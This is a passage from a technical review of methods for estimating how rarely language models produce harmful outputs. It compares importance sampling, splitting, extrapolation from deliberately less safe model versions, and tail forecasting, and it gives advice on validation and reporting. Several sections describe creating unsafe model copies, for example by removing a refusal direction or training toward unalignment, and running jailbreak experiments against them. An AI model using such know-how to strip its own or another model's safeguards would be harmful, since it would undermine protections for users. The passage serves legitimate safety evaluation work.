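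The errors were larger in practice. Across 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, about one estimate in 20 was off by more than a factor of 15. A likely reason is that the penalty cannot correct for routes to the event that the copy has stopped taking, because those routes don't appear in the training batches.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. Most were appearances of a single token. Some others required three tokens, in a set order or in any order, and others required a high score from a profanity classifier that adds up a weight for each word. Responses were up to 50 tokens long on GPT-2 Small and ten on Gemma-2. For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token responses, the trained copy needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten, while direct sampling would need 92 million.

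The method needs no examples of the event, which is a major advantage over twisted sequential Monte Carlo, but it needs a good surrogate. The surrogate for a single token is almost ideal. Yang and colleagues also estimated the probabilities of related events using a copy trained to produce the token "connect". The error grew when the event required more tokens or allowed alternatives. They did not test harm as rated by a language model judge, for which a surrogate would be harder to find.

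Summing token probabilities, the method that supplied the reference values, also estimates single-token events with much less compute. With the compute that Iterative Unalignment uses to train for one 50-token event, this sum would measure the rarest of those events to within about 3.5% and would also cover every other token in the vocabulary. These experiments are therefore a good test of Iterative Unalignment, but its practical value depends on events that can't be estimated this way.

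### What training does to the comparison

The table shows Yang and colleagues' results for three tokens appearing in order, again with the standard that 95% of estimates be within a factor of ten. The last two columns divide the amount direct sampling needs to meet this standard by the amount Iterative Unalignment needs.

| Tokens in order | Probability | Direct samples | Samples after training | Saving in samples | Saving in compute, with training |
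|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12 | 0.017 |
| the, was, people | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 113 | 0.42 |
| a, the, king | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 388 | 1.4 |
| the, was, village | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35 |

For the most common event, the trained copy needs a twelfth of the samples but about 60 times the compute. Training reduces total compute only for events whose probability is below a threshold somewhere between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the comparison had excluded training compute, Iterative Unalignment would have come out ahead in every row.

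The break-even point also depends on how many estimates share the training. In the jailbreak experiments by Liu and colleagues, training took 768 of LMTailRisk's 1,024 samples for each request. The original experiments chose one unsafe version for all 313 requests, and sharing 768 training samples across them would take about 2.5 per request. LMTailRisk may therefore be inefficient for a single request but efficient for a whole benchmark, while the weighted ensemble has to start again for each prompt.

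### Extending a trend from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, by Pernice and Aranguri, avoids importance weights altogether. It blends the logits of the original model with those of a less safe version:

w × (original logits) + (1 − w) × (less safe logits).

The blend is the less safe model at w = 0 and the original at w = 1. The method measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of w where compliance is common. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the compliance rates below 50% and extends it to w = 1.

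Pernice and Aranguri tested LMTailRisk on Qwen3-4B and a version with its refusal direction removed. They took requests that the original model had refused 100 times and predicted which ones would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. LMTailRisk separated the two groups as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many responses. But this test measures only how well the requests are ranked, so estimates that were all ten times too high would have scored the same. LMTailRisk also beat importance sampling, though that baseline sampled directly from the modified model, without LMTailRisk's mixing or its switch back to the original.

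The line can miss a kind of harm that the less safe model does not make more common. Suppose one kind has a probability of 10⁻¹ in the less safe model and falls steadily to 10⁻⁷ in the original, while another has a probability of 10⁻⁵ in both. Almost all the harm measured near the less safe model is of the first kind, so the line ends at 10⁻⁷, about 100 times below the true probability. More generally, if the probability of each kind changes exponentially with w, the logarithm of their total curves upwards, and the extended line ends too low. Including rates close to 100% in the fit causes the opposite error, because the curve flattens there and makes the line too shallow.

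Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reduce the number of measurements. ALE starts from a base model and a version fine-tuned to avoid some failure. It reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the token probabilities and continues past the base model until the failure is common:

log p_α = log p_base + α(log p_base − log p_tuned) − log Z,

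where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1 and the base model at α = 0.

In one example, researchers had fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and a completion failed if it used an ordinary equality test. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 completions failed. ALE calculates how quickly the log-probability of each failed completion changes with α. The average of these rates estimates the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, so one batch gives estimates of both the failure rate and this slope at that α. To choose α for the batch, ALE first measures how far the amplified model has moved from the base model at several values of α, which doesn't require judging any responses.

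The line then extends 5.5 units, from α = 4.5 to −1, which multiplies any error in the slope. If the individual rates had a standard deviation of 1, the sampling error in the slope alone would typically shift the final estimate by a factor of about 1.6. Any curve in the true trend would add more error.

Of ALE's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁵. Each estimate used up to about 1,000 judged completions, which can also be reweighted to give an importance sampling estimate. Importance sampling was more accurate for short expressions, where the failure took one form. For whole functions, failures took several forms that the amplified model did not always reproduce. Importance sampling cannot count a form that is missing from the completions, and it made large errors here that ALE's extrapolation avoided. Extrapolation can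 still be accurate when a form is missing if that form's frequency falls at the same rate as the others.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts instead of models. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. They measure this for a few hundred prompts and forecast the highest value among many thousands. They convert each probability p into

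ψ = −log(−log p)

and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that the upper end of this plot is often nearly a straight line. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability, p, is about 10⁻⁷ among 100 prompts and 3 × 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. Then −log p has halved from 16 to 8. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the highest probability would be about 2% among 10,000 prompts and 14% among 100,000.

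Jones and colleagues used prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous in a safety test than being too high.

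Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. Estimating the probability of any useful answer requires many responses per prompt. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling for this step, and LMTailRisk later used it. LMTailRisk used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the chance of encountering a high-risk request among the rest.

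The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model would break this assumption. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecast under changes in the prompt distribution.

### Errors on variations of a test question

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* looks for prompts that cause ordinary mistakes. It varies the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. A version counts as a failure if the majority answer over several responses is wrong. The fraction 2/7 appeared in 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on a problem about juggling balls.

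The method uses this concentration to choose its samples. It first draws every name and number uniformly, then makes the values that occur in failures more likely and repeats. Importance weights correct the final estimate. These weights depend only on the probabilities of the chosen values, which the tester sets, so the method needs no token probabilities and also works on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The method still draws some problems from the uniform distribution, which caps every weight.

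In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. It also distinguished two models with error rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on versions of one problem. But the search cannot begin until it has found some failures, and the researchers excluded model-problem pairs that produced too few. The method also draws each value independently, so it cannot single out failures that depend on a particular combination of values.

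### Which method suits which event?

The table compares what each method needs and the rarest cases that researchers have checked against direct measurements or other reference values.

| Method | Access needed | Rarest case checked | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble | Continuing a prefix; hidden states for the best guide | About 10⁻⁵ | The guide does not separate risky prefixes |
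| LMTailRisk | Model weights | About 10⁻⁴ in the original tests | The unsafe version misses a route to harm |
| Iterative Unalignment | Model weights and a differentiable surrogate | About 10⁻⁹ | Training settles on a few routes |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Logits of the model and a less safe version | About 10⁻⁵, ranking only | The trend changes before it reaches the original |
| ALE | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | About 10⁻⁵ | The trend curves |
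| Jones and colleagues' forecast | Token probabilities, or many responses per prompt | The worst of 90,000 prompts | Future prompts differ from the test prompts |
| Five-Nines method | Responses to prompts with adjustable parts | About 10⁻⁴ | The search finds no initial failures |

Direct sampling is usually the best choice for an event more common than about one in 1,000, because it needs no second model and its error is easy to calculate. For an outside tester who can only submit prompts and prefixes and read the continuations, the main alternative is splitting along generation, guided by a judge's score. Splitting along generation also suits a developer who expects to change the definition of harm later, since the stored responses remain usable.

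LMTailRisk suits harmful requests that a model usually refuses in its opening words, especially when there are hundreds of them and the weights are available. Iterative Unalignment has the strongest results for extremely rare events, but only for short texts with a precise surrogate. For a known failure that fine-tuning has suppressed, ALE can use the earlier version of the model that the developer already has, and comparing its two estimates may reveal a problem with one of them. Jones and colleagues' forecast concerns a population of prompts, so it can take its inputs from any method that measures individual prompts well.

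Unlike splitting, importance sampling lets the tester run each agent task from start to finish without saving or restoring the environment. The tools and websites respond to a given action with the same probabilities whichever model chose it, so those probabilities cancel from the weight. But the weight still depends on every token the agent writes, often many thousands, and the tester would have to let a deliberately unsafe agent use the tools.

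## How can an estimate be checked when the truth is out of reach?

An unbiased estimate is correct on average, but nearly every run can still be wrong in the same direction. Suppose a model can reach a harmful response by two routes. The first has a probability of one in a million, and its text shows warning signs that a guide can follow. The second has a probability of nine in a million, and its text looks ordinary until the harm appears. The true probability of harm is therefore one in 100,000.

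Splitting along generation measures the first route well because it copies the prefixes with warning signs. It also keeps 1,000 particles on ordinary-looking text, each with a weight of about 1/1,000. The chance that any of them takes the second route is about 0.9%.

| Result of a run | Share of runs | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route only | 99.1% | 1 in a million | 10 times too low |
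| One hit on the second route | 0.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times too high |

The average over many runs is correct, at one in 100,000, but ten runs have a 91% chance of all giving the first answer. A tester would need about 330 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the second route at least once. Those runs would contain 330,000 ordinary-looking particles, about as many responses as direct sampling would need to find the same route.

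### When repeated runs agree

Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, observed this pattern in static splitting. They used a problem with two random inputs, designed to mislead the algorithm. Near the centre of the distribution, the score rises fastest in one direction, so the particles move that way. Farther out, the score rises faster in another direction, where nearly all the failures lie. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) also constructs counterexamples to the method.

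The true probability was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Of 100 runs with 500 samples per level, 77 missed the main failure region. The remaining region has a probability of only 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so the estimates from these 77 runs should have been about 100 times too low. The other 23 runs tended to overestimate. The average of all 100 estimates was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, reasonably close to the true value, but hardly any single estimate was close.

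The usual error formula would not have revealed the problem. For a run that found only the smaller region, it gives a relative error of about 34%, plus an allowance for correlation between samples. According to *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026), subset simulation can miss important regions in this way when failures have several distinct causes.

Even an average over a very large number of runs may depend on a few extreme results. In the two-route simulations by Bréhier and colleagues, six million runs with closeness to the destination as the score gave an average estimate of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Without the 100 largest estimates, the average fell to 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹. When the score was distance from the start, removing the 100 largest estimates lowered the average by only about 10%.

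If a tester discarded any estimate a thousand times larger than the rest as a fault, that would remove 90% of the probability in the example at the start of this section. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates would be almost as damaging, giving about 1.06 in a million however many runs the tester made. Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*, therefore average the estimates, counting failed runs as zero, before taking the logarithm.

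Repeated runs also agree perfectly when a method has no randomness. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared their random sampler with one such method, which adds up the probabilities of the most likely pieces of text and discards the rest. On ten paragraphs scored with GPT-2, this method's values were lower than the random sampler's by factors of 1.3 to 2,200.

### Comparing with direct samples

Direct sampling can check the early levels, where hits are still common. Suppose one response in 1,000 reaches an intermediate threshold. Among 100,000 direct samples, about 100 will reach it, enough to estimate that probability to within about 10%. If the splitting estimate disagrees, the cause could be wrong weights, mishandled ties or Markov chain moves that work badly.

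Agreement at this threshold would not rule out the second route. Even if every response on that route passed the threshold, they would add only nine in a million to a rate of one in 1,000, a change of less than 1%.

The tester can also check the same direct samples for the final event. If none of the 100,000 is harmful, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability is below three in 100,000, whatever the score may have missed. The bound in *SCARCE* cannot provide an upper limit on the probability, because it only limits overestimates.

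In the two-route example, the direct samples would contain at least one harmful response 63% of the time. Seeing exactly one would be only weak evidence against an estimate of one in a million, since that estimate implies a 10% chance of at least one. Seeing two or more would be strong evidence against it, since the estimate implies about a 0.5% chance of that.

### Counting ancestors and weights

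Because final particles are often related, the program should record which starting particle each one descends from and count the distinct ancestors.

Some loss of ancestors is normal. With six levels, a conditional probability of 0.1 at each, and 1,000 particles per level, random copying alone leaves the last 100 hits descended from only about 27 of the original particles, even if every survivor is equally promising. A count of two or three would be a much clearer warning. In static splitting, good moves make the copies independent of their ancestors, so the tester should also check whether related particles still share an opening or a subject.

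Effective sample size does a similar job for weighted hits. If the hits have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, it is

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

This equals the number of hits when all the weights are equal, and is close to one when a single weight dominates.

Both measures can look excellent when a run has missed most of the probability. Suppose a run of the two-route example finds 500 equally weighted hits on the first route, descended from dozens of ancestors. Its effective sample size is 500. If the run also finds one response on the second route, that response has nearly all the weight, and the effective sample size falls to about one.

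Yang and colleagues give the same warning about importance sampling, and do not treat a high effective sample size as proof of coverage.

### Changing the score or the starting point

Another check is to repeat the estimate with a different score. For splitting along generation, both scores should give the same average, so a clear difference means that at least one set of runs has missed something. Both sets should also find the same types of response.

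In an example from physics, *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) compared the average time that simulated particles took to reach the rare region. With two scores, this time changed with conditions as it did in direct simulation, but with a third it changed quite differently. For language models, a tester could compare the lengths, openings and subjects of the harmful responses.

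Two scores can miss the same route. A harm classifier and a language model judge might both rate the second route's text as harmless until its last sentence. A score based on the model's hidden states might distinguish it from harmless text earlier, but only if the model's internal computations already differ between the two.

A different starting population can help when someone already has an example of the failure. If a red team (people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave) finds a harmful response unlike any of the final particles, the tester can start cut-and-regenerate chains from that response and see whether the population contains anything similar. The tester can't simply add these chains to the estimate, because the red team did not draw that response from the model's ordinary distribution. But the chains may reveal a route to the failure that the score has missed.

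Kinnear and DiazDelaO's remedy can be used without already knowing of a failure. Their algorithm divides the input space into regions and continues splitting separately in each, so the highest-scoring particles overall cannot take over the whole population. For processes that unfold over time, Bréhier and colleagues suggest copying particles more often along a route that the runs have sampled too little, which keeps the estimate unbiased if the particles are weighted correctly. Neither remedy helps if the population has no particles on the missing route and the early text on that route can't be distinguished from ordinary text.

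### Test events with known probabilities

A tester can run the whole procedure on an event whose probability is available another way. The simplest case is a bigram model, which chooses each symbol by looking only at the previous one. Suppose the event is that a target symbol appears within T positions. Let ψ_t(s) be the probability that it appears after position t, given that the current symbol is s and the target has not appeared yet. Then

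ψ_t(s) = p(target | s) + Σ p(v | s) ψ_{t+1}(v),

where the sum runs over all symbols v except the target, and ψ_T = 0. A program starts at the end and works backwards. With 256 symbols and 100 positions, this takes about 6.6 million multiplications.

The calculation also gives the exact value of every prefix, so the tester can first run splitting with a perfect guide. If the estimates are still wrong, the fault lies in the program or the population size.

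Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used a bigram model for a harder test. They estimated the probability that generated text, once a program has divided it into words, begins with a given paragraph. Many raw strings lead to the same words, but they could still calculate this probability exactly. On ten paragraphs taken together, two unbiased methods that resampled with replacement had relative errors near 100% even with thousands of particles, as happens when nearly all of an estimator's estimates are close to zero. Their own method, which considers every possible continuation and keeps distinct prefixes instead of duplicates, reduced the error to 17%.

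Token events allow similar tests on real language models, because the sums of token probabilities described earlier give precise reference values. For the rarest events that Yang and colleagues tested, these values had standard errors of 0.74% on GPT-2 Small and 1.3% on Gemma-2.

A tester could also plant a hidden route by defining the event as the appearance of either of two tokens and giving the guide information about only one. Adding both tokens' probabilities at each step until either appears gives the reference value. Repeated runs would then show how often the procedure misses the other token and whether any of the warning signs reveal the miss.

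The choice of error measure matters in these tests. Mean squared relative error penalises an underestimate by at most 1, which is the penalty for always returning zero. On one token with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰, Yang and colleagues' estimates were the worst in their comparison, but this measure showed the greatest improvement over direct sampling. They instead use the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(estimate / true probability)|,

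and count a zero as an infinite error. Like the loss function of Parulekar and Liu, this makes large underestimates costly. But it ignores the worst 5% of runs, so it would not show the hundredfold overestimates in the two-route example.

Success on token events mainly shows that the calculation works. It is weaker evidence that the method will work for a harmful plan written in ordinary words, where there may be no signal as informative as a token's probability.

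### What PosteriorBench tests

When a splitting run works well, its weighted hits represent the posterior, which is the model's distribution over responses that show the behaviour. *PosteriorBench*, by Xun and colleagues, measures how closely other samplers match this distribution by comparing their outputs with genuine hits from its collection of one billion responses.

The benchmark uses KL divergence in both directions. The forward divergence is large when a sampler rarely produces responses common among the genuine hits. The reverse divergence is large when the sampler's hits are unnatural for the original model.

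No method was accurate with little computation. Adding a system prompt or steering the model's activations required little, but these methods stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on genuine hits matched them after about a million runs and kept improving.

Xun and colleagues also used each sampler to estimate the behaviour's probability from 960 responses. The most accurate method, fine-tuning with the largest budget, was typically off by a factor of about four. Mixing the fine-tuned model's predictions with the original model's reduced that factor to about 3.3. The best prompt-based methods were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90.

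Theory explains much of this. If D is the forward divergence and r the share of a sampler's responses that are hits, an accurate estimate needs about

e^D / r

responses. On one profanity task, D was 3.1 for a fine-tuned model and at least 25 for a selected system prompt. Even if every response were a hit, the fine-tuned model would need about 22 responses, while the prompt would need tens of billions. Direct sampling finds this behaviour about once in 18,000 responses, so it would be far more efficient than the prompt.

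Across all the methods, 4,968 samplers produced the behaviour often enough to pass the benchmark's threshold. By this formula, 960 responses were enough for 1,394 of them, and the median estimate in that group was only 7% too low. The other samplers mostly underestimated, and the shortfall grew with the number of responses the formula required.

These results are relevant to splitting but don't test it. Xun and colleagues excluded methods that need a continuous score, and their benchmark requires each sampler to calculate the probability of any given response, which splitting does not do. However, the collection would make a good test for splitting because it contains at least 500 hits for each task, which keeps the standard errors of the reference probabilities below 5%. Someone could run splitting on the same prompts, compare its estimates with the reference probabilities, and check whether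 the final particles include every common type of hit. This test would cover only short responses and fairly common events.

### What to report

| Item | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Distribution | The fixed prompt or the rule for drawing prompts; for an agent, also the tools and environment |
| Decoding settings | Model version, system prompt, temperature, any truncation of unlikely tokens, maximum length |
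| Event and judge | The exact threshold, the judge's version and instructions, and the results of any human checks |
| Levels | The score, the position of each level or bin, the fraction that passed, and how the program handled ties |
| Total cost | All model runs and judge ratings, including training, tuning and abandoned attempts |
| Runs | The number of runs, every estimate, and how many runs had no hits |
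| Validation | The rarest event checked against a known answer, and how similar it was to the event of interest |

The first three rows should define the probability completely, without reference to splitting. Eshra and colleagues define their target this way, so another group could estimate the same quantity with a different method.

The individual estimates matter because very different sets of results can have the same average. Ten runs that each give one in a million have the same average as nine that give zero and one that gives one in 100,000, but the second average depends entirely on a single run.

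A report should state the range over which the method was validated separately from the estimate. In the two-route example, a tester might report that ten splitting runs gave an estimate of about one in a million, and that splitting had matched direct sampling for probabilities down to one in 1,000. If 100,000 direct samples contained no harmful responses, the tester could add that the true probability was below three in 100,000 with 95% confidence. That upper bound would be correct, even though the estimate was ten times too low.
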